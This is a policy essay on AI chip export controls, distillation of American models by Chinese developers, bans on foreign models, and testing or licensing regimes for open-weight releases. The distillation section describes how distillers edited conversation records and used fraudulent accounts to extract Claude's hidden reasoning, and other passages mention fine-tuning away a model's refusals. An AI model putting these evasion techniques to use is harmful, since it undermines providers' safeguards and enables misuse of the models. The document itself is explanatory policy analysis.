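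## Chip controls, distillation, export licences and bans on foreign models

Governments can let developers publish the weights of large AI models while restricting other things that cross borders, chiefly advanced chips and foreign companies' access to hosted models. Limits on drone sales work in much the same way, restricting a weapon's hardware but not its software. Governments can also control the models directly, by requiring a licence to send weights abroad or by keeping foreign models out of the domestic market. If one of these controls kept dangerous capabilities from the people it was meant to stop, a government could also have fast innovation and open release.

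### What chip controls can slow

Training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but running it takes far fewer, even for a model as large as Kimi K3. Limiting chip sales can therefore delay or weaken a rival's next model, but not one the rival has already trained. Kimi K3's weights left China as a download, so customs officers could not stop them.

Chip controls mainly delay Chinese AI developers. They affect criminals and terrorists only if they delay the release of the next strong Chinese open-weight model. Dario Amodei, who supports strict controls, says in Anthropic's July 2026 statement that his main fear is an authoritarian government building stronger AI than the United States and using it for military dominance or repression. He writes that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. Rules on publishing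 weights wouldn't affect that model, but a shortage of chips might. He expects chip controls to help only indirectly against misuse by criminals.

### The American rules at the end of 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, has changed or clarified the chip rules three times this year:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January | BIS considers sales of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China case by case, where it previously presumed it would refuse |
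| May | BIS confirms that companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate |
| November | Exporters need a licence to supply overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and for most sales to five more countries |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls in January, with conditions. The Federal Register text requires the exporter to certify that American buyers have enough of the chip, that production for China won't take factory capacity from them, and that the recipient has adequate security. An independent tester in the United States must also verify the chip's performance.

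The Council on Foreign Relations warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 at the earliest. Sales on that scale now look unlikely. Nvidia announced on November 17 that it was halting sales to China, and Beijing has been blocking imports of the company's chips, according to *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter that summarises press reports.

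The May guidance, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), dealt with purchases outside China. According to Quartz (2026), the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had been getting advanced chips through their operations in countries such as Malaysia. BIS said the guidance clarified a requirement dating from 2023.

Chinese companies could still rent chips. The government tried to close that gap with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs one. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and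 Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer has an American headquarters or parent.

The law firm Morrison Foerster gives the threshold in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that accounts for arithmetic precision. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. That is enough to run Kimi K3 for many customers but far fewer than developers use to train a leading model. The rule therefore restricts training and mostly doesn't affect people who want to run published models.

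Chinese companies may find ways round the rule. They could rent computing power through a front company, or spread their work over unlinked data centres so that each stays under the limit. The rule exempts systems that recommend products and videos, so a data centre could misdescribe its work to qualify. BIS expects data centres to check who owns their customers, but the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese firms, suggests that this is difficult. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that American investigators are looking into possible export violations by Megaspeed, and that Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped through the country to Malaysia.

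Diplomacy also affects how strictly officials apply the controls. President Trump suggested in November that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The new rule gives data centres already serving Chinese companies 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, so it is too early to judge it.

### What China can build with its own chips

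Epoch AI has estimated the capacity of a data centre that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, worked it out in three steps:

1. They identified the cooling equipment in satellite images and calculated how much heat it could remove. This gave a limit of 286 megawatts for the computers in four buildings.
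2. They used Huawei's chip sales around the time each building opened to estimate which chips were inside. Three buildings seemed to be running, with about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
3. They converted these into H100s. A 910C does about 0.76 times as much work as an H100, which puts the site at about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity as Horinger. The estimate for Horinger has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

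The shortage extends well beyond one site. Somala and Bye (2026) calculate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's entire 2028 domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

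Yet the best Chinese open-weight model trails the best public hosted models by only about three months. Some critics conclude that the controls have failed, and Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends abandoning export controls that don't achieve their aims. Chinese developers weren't limited to Chinese chips. Parekh, summarising The Information, writes that Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and that these chips were vital in training Kimi K3. Kimi K3 is therefore better evidence that the controls had gaps than that chips don't matter. It is still a poor result for the controls, because closing those gaps won't bring back the published weights.

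### Distillation as a substitute for chips

Chinese developers have also made up for missing chips by distilling American models. Amodei points out that this takes much less computing power than training from scratch. He thinks it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, but not level with them.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This is partly a commercial complaint, but distillation can also spread dangerous capabilities. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) added that Zhipu had distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models. If that is right, some of the hacking skill in Zhipu's models came from hosted models whose providers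 were trying to control it.

Distillers most want the reasoning that Claude writes out before it answers. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, 许 (Xu) describes a test in which Anthropic trained one model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. The model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

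Anthropic's defences therefore concentrate on hiding the reasoning. Distillers had edited conversation records to draw it out, so recently created accounts can no longer do this with Anthropic's newest models. Older Claude models also can't read the newest models' reasoning. A classifier blocks requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or copy it into the answer. Anthropic charges for many of the blocked requests and has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began.

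Anthropic estimates that distillers now get 90 to 99% less data. But it can count only the attempts it notices, and a rival that loses 90% of its data loses less than 90% of the benefit. Distillers can also move to a provider with weaker defences, so Anthropic has asked other companies to adopt similar measures. Those companies would lose revenue, since distillers are paying customers. Anthropic says it refused them trillions of tokens of paid usage. Parekh reports that OpenAI has also become much stricter since September.

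The US government has mostly left companies to deal with distillation themselves. By mid-October the executive branch had issued no comprehensive policy on it, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). White House AI adviser David Sacks suggested that the companies' own defences reduced the need for government intervention. A law against distillation in general would also restrict a lot of ordinary work. The signatories of NVIDIA's July open letter note that developers routinely use one model's outputs to improve or test another, and they want narrower rules against unlawful copying.

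These defences work only for hosted models. Anyone with a model's weights can generate as much of its reasoning as they like, and no company can cut off their access. If American open-weight models catch up with the best hosted ones, Chinese developers will be able to distil from them freely, so the policy of encouraging such models works against the effort to stop distillation.

In internal discussions in October, DeepSeek's researchers reportedly estimated that losing all access to distillation could widen the gap between the best American and Chinese models to nine months, from between three and six. The figure is a guess, which Parekh took from The Information, but the researchers should know how much they depend on American models. A nine-month gap would give defenders with access to the best hosted models much more time to repair software than they have now.

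### Export licences for weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for exporting model weights. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that it applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Published weights were exempt because, according to Tech Policy Press, nobody can contain a model's distribution once it is public.

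Under the exemption, a company might need a licence to copy its secret weights to one data centre abroad, but not to publish the same weights for the whole world. The rule would have delayed foreign customers and data centres that obeyed the law, but thieves would have ignored it. BIS never enforced the rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop it, and formally removed it in November 2026 as part of the new chip regulation.

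Requiring licences for open models too would have ended this inconsistency, but the models would no longer have been open. An article in Just Security argues that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, and that the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States.

### The June 2026 directive

The Commerce Department went further with two hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. On June 12, 2026, it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to them, even someone in the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees (Cody, 2026, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the restriction nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional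 safeguards.

The order's legal basis was uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes it as an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce impose a licence requirement on a particular company by notifying it directly. One question raised in the essay is whether a provider has exported anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply, since the weights stay on the provider's servers.

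The directive cut off access within hours or days, but it also cut off every American customer, including those using the models for defence. Foreign attackers, meanwhile, could use other models. Cody thinks this made the restriction hard to sustain. If Anthropic could have blocked only foreigners, some of them would probably have opened false accounts, as the distillers had.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but "only at the right chokepoints". A licence for weights, for example, is useful only while the developer has the sole copies, so a directive to stop an American company from releasing a dangerous model would have to come before publication. Chinese companies don't have to obey such a directive, so Washington can influence their models mainly through the chips and the outputs of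 American models that they use for training.

### The July 2026 dispute over Chinese models

In the summer of 2026 American officials also considered restricting domestic use of Chinese models. An interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that the administration delayed the listing to avoid friction with Beijing. On July 8 the State Department warned American companies about the risks of Chinese models, according to Open Source For You, a trade magazine.

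Then Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a much lower price. On July 20 Axios reported that officials were looking for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them, including limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings (*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*, 2026). They were also considering harsher measures. Lawfare mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table".

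Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and many other companies responded with their open letter, dated July 24. They opposed a ban on open weights and asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared data sets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic refused to sign, and critics including Sacks accused it of using safety to defend its business.

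Amodei published his statement on Monday, July 27, the day Moonshot released K3's weights. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He proposed three other measures:

- Keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and stop smuggling.
- Deter distillation on an industrial scale.
- Require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, ideally with China's participation.

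Techdirt (2026) replied that Anthropic would allow open models while banning the conditions that make good ones possible. This criticism is partly fair for Chinese models, which chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would both weaken, but less so for American ones. American developers can buy chips freely, and testing need not prevent the release of a model that turns out to be safe. Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but a ban would have helped it more directly, and Amodei opposed one.

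### What Washington has done since

Zhou found that by mid-October the government had neither put the Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation nor banned their models from the American market. Congress was considering narrower limits on the government's own use:

| Proposal | What it would prohibit | Stage in mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on them | Introduced in the House on October 1 |
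| Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill | The Defense Department buying or using models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu and others, or models derived from them | Proposed, not yet law |

These limits could affect many private companies. An American firm that built its software on Kimi K3 might be unable to sell it to a federal agency, and Zhou expects government suppliers to use Chinese models less as a result. To prevent relabelling, the Senate's text also covers models substantially derived from a restricted one through fine-tuning, distillation or merging. An agency can ask a supplier which model its product is based on, but may struggle to prove that the answer is false.

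American companies have continued to develop alternatives. Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October. Nvidia had invested about $800 million in the company and was reportedly discussing a larger role. A comment from the Atlantic Council favours this response and argues that bans often replace the harder work of making policy on complex technical issues.

### What a ban would achieve

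People have proposed restrictions on Chinese models for several reasons, and a ban would serve some much better than others.

A ban would do almost nothing to prevent misuse. Amodei observes that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", and someone willing to break into a hospital's network won't be deterred by a rule about which model to use. Open Source For You reports that officials acknowledge they can't realistically block models people have already downloaded. The ban would take models away from law-abiding defenders, which by Commey's calculation gives adversaries a longer lead.

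Another reason for a ban is to punish theft. CEPA, an American think tank, reports that supporters of a ban say Chinese companies built their models on stolen American technology. Putting a company such as Moonshot on the Entity List would cut it off from American suppliers, which could hurt its business. A ban on using its published models would hurt Moonshot less, because it earns nothing directly from most downloads, and would also punish American users who had no part in the distillation.

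Procurement limits are a suitable way to protect government systems, since an agency can decide what it buys. A model might behave badly even on the agency's own computers, and this could matter more in a weapons system than in an online shop. But a model's country of origin is a crude guide to its safety. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes handling the risk through mandatory safety testing, as for any other model.

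A ban would be most effective at protecting American AI companies from cheaper competitors. Chinese models accounted for 45–46% of the tokens that businesses sent through OpenRouter, according to Open Source For You. Many of those businesses would have to pay more under a ban, although OpenRouter is only one marketplace and probably attracts customers who compare prices.

### Where the use would go

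If a model were banned, some people would stop using it, and others would use it where the government could see less. An American company that hosts Kimi K3 can keep records, close accounts and answer a court order. If the US government banned American companies from hosting it, most honest businesses would probably switch to another model. People with a strong reason to use K3 could rent it from a foreign host or run it themselves. A start-up could also fine-tune it and sell the result under another name.

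An April 2025 article in Tech Policy Press similarly warns that broad export controls may push activity into other jurisdictions and reduce "visibility into where models are actually going".

Nobody has measured this effect for a ban on models, but other border controls have moved activity elsewhere. After the United States cracked down on chip smuggling about a year ago, renting chips abroad became more popular among Chinese developers, according to Parekh. The distillers used fraudulent accounts to get round Anthropic's regional restrictions on Claude. The new route isn't always harder to see. A data centre in Malaysia has an address and an owner, so American officials could regulate it more easily than a smuggling ring. A ban on hosted Chinese models would be more likely to reduce visibility, because the obvious alternative is running them on a private computer.

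A Just Security article on technological power argues that if Washington instead restricted American open-weight models, it would push users abroad towards Chinese models without slowing Chinese progress, because most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to develop leading models and will build on open ones. China's lead in open-weight models already gives them a reason to choose Chinese ones.

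## Testing, licensing and staged release before publication

Chip controls limit what developers can build, and bans on foreign models limit who may use those models. The last chance to keep a dangerous model's weights private is just before the developer publishes them. At that point, a government can sort models by capability or make developers wait until defenders have prepared.

Four instruments work at this point, and they bind a developer to very different degrees:

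| Instrument | What the developer has to do | If the tests go badly |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | Nothing, though it may give government testers early access | The developer decides |
| Mandatory testing | Have the model tested before release | The developer may still publish, unless the law adds a power to block |
| Licensing | Wait for approval | The government refuses |
| Staged release | Start with a limited version or a few users | The developer can stop before the full weights are out |

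Mandatory testing and licensing have both been proposed before. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models around the time of the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal later proposed compulsory testing at the Department of Energy for any developer whose systems crossed a computing threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

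The difference between testing and licensing is modest for a hosted model, because a provider that launches despite a bad result can still withdraw the model later. Published weights cannot be recalled, so a government that can test an open-weight model but not block its release can only learn of a risk it has no way to control.

### The American review and its exemption

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security" (Fortune, *Congress needs an AI framework now*, 2026), that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In early August, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the guidelines exempt open-weight models made by American companies. The White House had no plans to publish the framework.

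There is a reasonable case for the exemption. American open models trail the best hosted ones, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on the day of its release. If government testers have already examined hosted models with the same abilities, they may learn little from another review. A review also takes time, and Chinese developers don't have to wait for it. The exemption also fits the AI Action Plan, which lets developers decide whether to publish their models.

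But a finding that a hosted model is safe enough depends partly on its provider's filters and monitoring, which a published model of equal ability would lack. The exemption also overlooks that review before release is more urgent for open-weight models, since officials can review a hosted model after launch and still act on the result. For the same reason, Tse and colleagues conclude that the test thresholds for extra precautions should be lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Their advice is somewhat more credible because Zhipu, a company that releases open-weight models, helped write it.

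The exemption also encourages the wrong choice, because a company that expected a bad review could avoid it by publishing its model's weights. Few companies would publish for that reason alone, since they would lose most of their hosting revenue, but a company that already planned to publish has no reason to ask for a review. Because the exemption is based on American open models lagging behind, it should at least end when they catch up.

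By December, pre-release checks on hosted models could hardly be called voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. It also reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Because no framework has been published, it is unclear whether open models are still exempt.

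### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would put a review of this kind into law. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released the draft text of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act at about the same time, and Representative Lori Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation regime for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much a developer has to do before release, as Hashim and colleagues describe:

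| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators working inside the company | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Condition for release | The model meets safety standards the government has set | The government approves the model | No binding federal safety standard |
| Who may stop a release | The Commerce Secretary | The government, by withholding approval | The government, if it finds the model dangerous |

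None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws. That is a large change from June, when Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed suspending state AI laws for three years. Seven weeks later, on July 23, they introduced the part of that draft on frontier models as the first FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, so the SAFE AI Act, which Maloy sponsors, is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

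Which models count as advanced matters as much as who tests them. The July version of FRONTIER applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and placed heavier duties on developers with more revenue and research spending. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, every frontier developer had to publish a report on a new model's capabilities, restrictions and risks by the time it deployed the model. Large developers also had to report catastrophic risks from models they used only internally. The largest were also covered by a section on independent verification by organisations that the Commerce Department would license. Each violation could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

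Unless a definition exempts open-weight models, both SAFE and MONITOR would treat a covered one like any other model, and the White House's exemption would end. Under SAFE, government evaluators test a model before internal or external deployment, and publishing the weights is external deployment. MONITOR requires approval before release, which includes publication. The SAFE sponsors' November announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), does not mention open weights. In it, Jacobs speaks of "targeted emergency authority" against models that pose a serious and immediate danger. For an open model, that authority is useful only if officials recognise the danger before the weights are published.

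Altered copies are harder to deal with. The July FRONTIER Act required a fresh report when a frontier developer deployed a "substantially modified" model. That suits a company updating its own product, but a stranger who removes the refusals from a downloaded copy is a different case. A statute drafted by the policy writer Dean Ball covers this case by treating anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise substantially modifies a model as the developer of the altered version. This is fair to the original company, which can't supervise strangers, but it leaves responsibility for the most dangerous copies with people who may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay.

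How well a testing requirement works also depends on the testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that such a requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", referring to the government's existing testing centre. The institute suggests that, with roughly five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors. Covering open weights would add companies such as Amazon, Nvidia and Reflection, and testing their models requires the extra work of hostile fine-tuning.

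The other difficulty is timing. SAFE would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary the power to issue emergency halts, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, which is six times the current lag between hosted and open-weight models.

Congress may well adopt weaker rules. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for developers and a federal power to block unsafe models, with companies able to challenge a block in federal court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A draft that Anthropic circulated in October would allow blocking only when a model threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*,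 argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

### Whether testing would end open release

Opponents of rules like these say they would end open models. They argued this most forcefully in 2024 against California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that people would hesitate to build on a model that might be switched off. Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, narrowed the requirement to copies the developer controlled, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Opponents have raised the same concern in Washington, where on December 2 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access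 to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

Sponsors mostly answer that their bills cover few developers. The July FRONTIER Act limited its coverage to developers that spend heavily on AI research, and Rep. Obernolte's office promised in a press release that smaller innovators could keep building "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape". Maloy defends SAFE by arguing that companies building the most powerful systems should show "they've done their homework" before those systems are widely used.

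This is a good answer for most open models. A crop-disease model that runs on a phone, for example, is far below all of these thresholds. The answer is weaker for a company that wants to publish a leading model, because the bills are aimed at such companies.

A company that releases model weights openly should worry most about legal duties it can't perform. Tse and colleagues reviewed a general risk-management framework for frontier AI and found that many of its protocols depend on the developer being able to limit access, monitor use or roll back a release. A law requiring continuous monitoring of users would in effect ban open release, even for a model that passed every test, while a law requiring testing beforehand would not. Legislators could avoid much of this dispute by checking whether a developer who no longer controls the model could fulfil each duty.

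Licensing could also delay releases. Open-weight developers compete partly on being early, and the best Chinese model is about three months behind the best hosted models. If approval took three months, it would delay an American model by as much as that gap, and a Chinese equivalent that no American agency had tested might come out first. A deadline for the regulator would help, but the tests would be less thorough.

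Supporters of binding rules consider voluntary promises inadequate. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits. Their main evidence is this summer's incidents with hosted and unreleased models. The argument also applies to open weights, because a company that skips a test before release can't make up for it later.

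### The European exemption and its limits

The European Union's AI Act, which is already binding, requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers are exempt from the first two duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and a description of its architecture and use.

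The licence has to be open, which under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025 means that users must be free to use, modify and redistribute the model. Restrictions triggered by a user's size disqualify a licence. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 would probably fail because it requires some companies with more than $20 million in revenue to sign a separate agreement.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission can also add a model trained with less computation because of its capabilities or reach, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. A provider can argue that its model should not be in the class. Providers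 of models in the class must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

Europe's rules are closer to mandatory testing than to licensing, because a provider needs no approval to publish a model. The European Commission's main powers apply after publication. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require measures to reduce risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or recall it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

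These powers work well for hosted models but less well for open-weight ones. The Commission can order a company to stop offering an open-weight model in Europe, but it can't recall the copies people have already made. The threat of a fine might still persuade a developer to test properly before publishing, at least if it has European customers to lose.

The European Commission treats someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power of the original training. This threshold spares ordinary businesses a lot of paperwork, but it also excludes the usual ways of removing safeguards, which take a tiny fraction of that amount.

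### Compute, capability and where to draw the line

Legislators like computing power as a threshold because a developer knows the number before training ends, and officials can check it against the chips and time used. A common estimate is six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so:

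6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is well above the European threshold and below the 10²⁶ threshold in the July FRONTIER Act. DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying R1, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the European threshold. Yet at release R1 was only 130 days behind the best hosted models. The European threshold would have covered the American open model but not the Chinese one, though R1 was, by most accounts at the time, the more worrying release.

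A higher training-compute threshold misses more models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier, so a rule based only on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have missed some of the most capable models in the world. Distillation makes this problem worse for open-weight models because it adds capability with relatively little computing power.

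The alternative is to test what a model can do, since capability is what people worry about. OpenAI asked Congress in September for rules of this kind, with independent assessment and evaluations that models must pass before deployment (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026). But tests can overstate or understate a model's capabilities. Tse and colleagues also note that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

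A stricter pass mark stops more dangerous models but also blocks more safe ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers want to publish 20 leading open-weight models a year and two of them are dangerous. If a test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, the regulator would block an average of 1.8 safe models a year and let a dangerous one through about every five years. With a stricter pass mark, the test might catch 99% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 30% of safe ones. The regulator would then let a dangerous model through about once in fifty years, but would block more than five safe ones a year.

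A lenient test is probably right for hosted models, since the provider can withdraw a dangerous model that passes. For open-weight models, the right strictness depends on the danger, because failing to catch a model that helps with hacking is easier to tolerate than failing to catch one that could help someone start a pandemic. A strict test for biology and a looser one for hacking would block fewer useful models than a strict test for both.

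Tse and colleagues add that a capability score alone is not enough. They would also consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it and how well society could cope. They use "yellow lines" as early warnings before a model reaches a "red line", an unacceptable outcome. This approach is sensible for a developer's own judgement, but a regulator would find it hard to defend in court because two careful officials could apply it to the same model and disagree. Anthropic's proposed threshold, measured in deaths and dollars, has a similar weakness because officials would have to forecast the harm before release.

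The workable compromise is to use measures that are easy to apply to decide which models must be tested, and then use each model's capabilities to decide what happens next. Computing power can be the initial measure if the threshold is low and another route, such as research spending or designation by the Commission, catches the models it misses.

### One open model under each set of rules

An imaginary American start-up trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The model turns out to be very good at building attacks from published security fixes. The start-up wants to put the weights on Hugging Face next month, under a licence that charges large hosting companies.

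| Rules | Does the model fall under them? | What happens before publication |
|---|---|---|
| US voluntary review, as reported in August | No, American open models are exempt | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act, with the July trigger | Apparently not, since it is under 10²⁶ operations | Nothing |
| MONITOR Act | If it counts as an advanced model | The start-up waits for approval |
| SAFE AI Act | If it counts as a frontier model | Government evaluators test it, and the Commerce Secretary may block it |
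| EU AI Act | Yes, above 10²⁵ operations | The start-up notifies the Commission, tests the model and reduces the risks, but needs no approval |

At the end of 2026, only the first and last rows are in force. The start-up could lawfully publish in the United States without showing the model to the government. It would have duties in Europe, where its licence would matter little because a model with systemic risk loses the exemption.

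Suppose the developer publishes the weights, and a month later someone spends 10²² operations training away the model's refusals. In Europe, that person would not become a provider, because 10²² is far below the one-third cutoff of 2 × 10²⁵. Under Ball's draft, they would count as the developer of the altered model, though enforcement would depend on finding them. The July FRONTIER Act would not have covered the altered copy unless it brought the modifier over the Act's threshold.

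If the developer is Chinese, SAFE and MONITOR might govern what it offers in the American market, but no American official could stop it from uploading the weights in Beijing. The European duties formally apply to any provider that makes a model available in the EU, but a company with little business there could ignore the fine. An American licensing system therefore controls the most dangerous open model only when an American company built it, which is not usually the case at the end of 2026.

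### Staged releases so far

Developers have staged releases voluntarily, with mixed results. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it was worried about automated fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November, 264 days after the announcement.

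The staged release of GPT-2 let researchers compare models of different sizes. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of text from each size, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest, which was already public. OpenAI gave this modest increase as a reason to publish the full model. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse by then, but the episode doesn't show whether that was because the model was harmless or because the delay worked.

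OpenAI also didn't control when a full-size GPT-2 became available. In August 2019 two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original two and a half months later, and over that period its waiting delayed only people who didn't want to use the students' version.

Moonshot staged the release of Kimi K3 by type of access instead of model size, offering a hosted version eleven days before it published the weights. Zhipu gave security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3. Both periods are long enough to notice an embarrassing failure or an obvious pattern of abuse in hosted traffic. They are too short to fix much vulnerable software, as the slow patching of the flaws that Mythos Preview found suggests.

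A head start helps only if defenders finish before attackers find a substitute, so a law that set one waiting period for all models would often make it too short or too long. A regulator could make the wait depend on what testers find. A model with no new dangerous capabilities could be released at once, while one that is unusually good at exploiting browsers could be held until the main browser makers have shipped fixes. Waiting would achieve little for a model that helps with pathogens.

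### Free speech and licences for weights

In the United States, courts applying the First Amendment are suspicious of any rule that requires permission before speaking, such as a licence to publish. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections.

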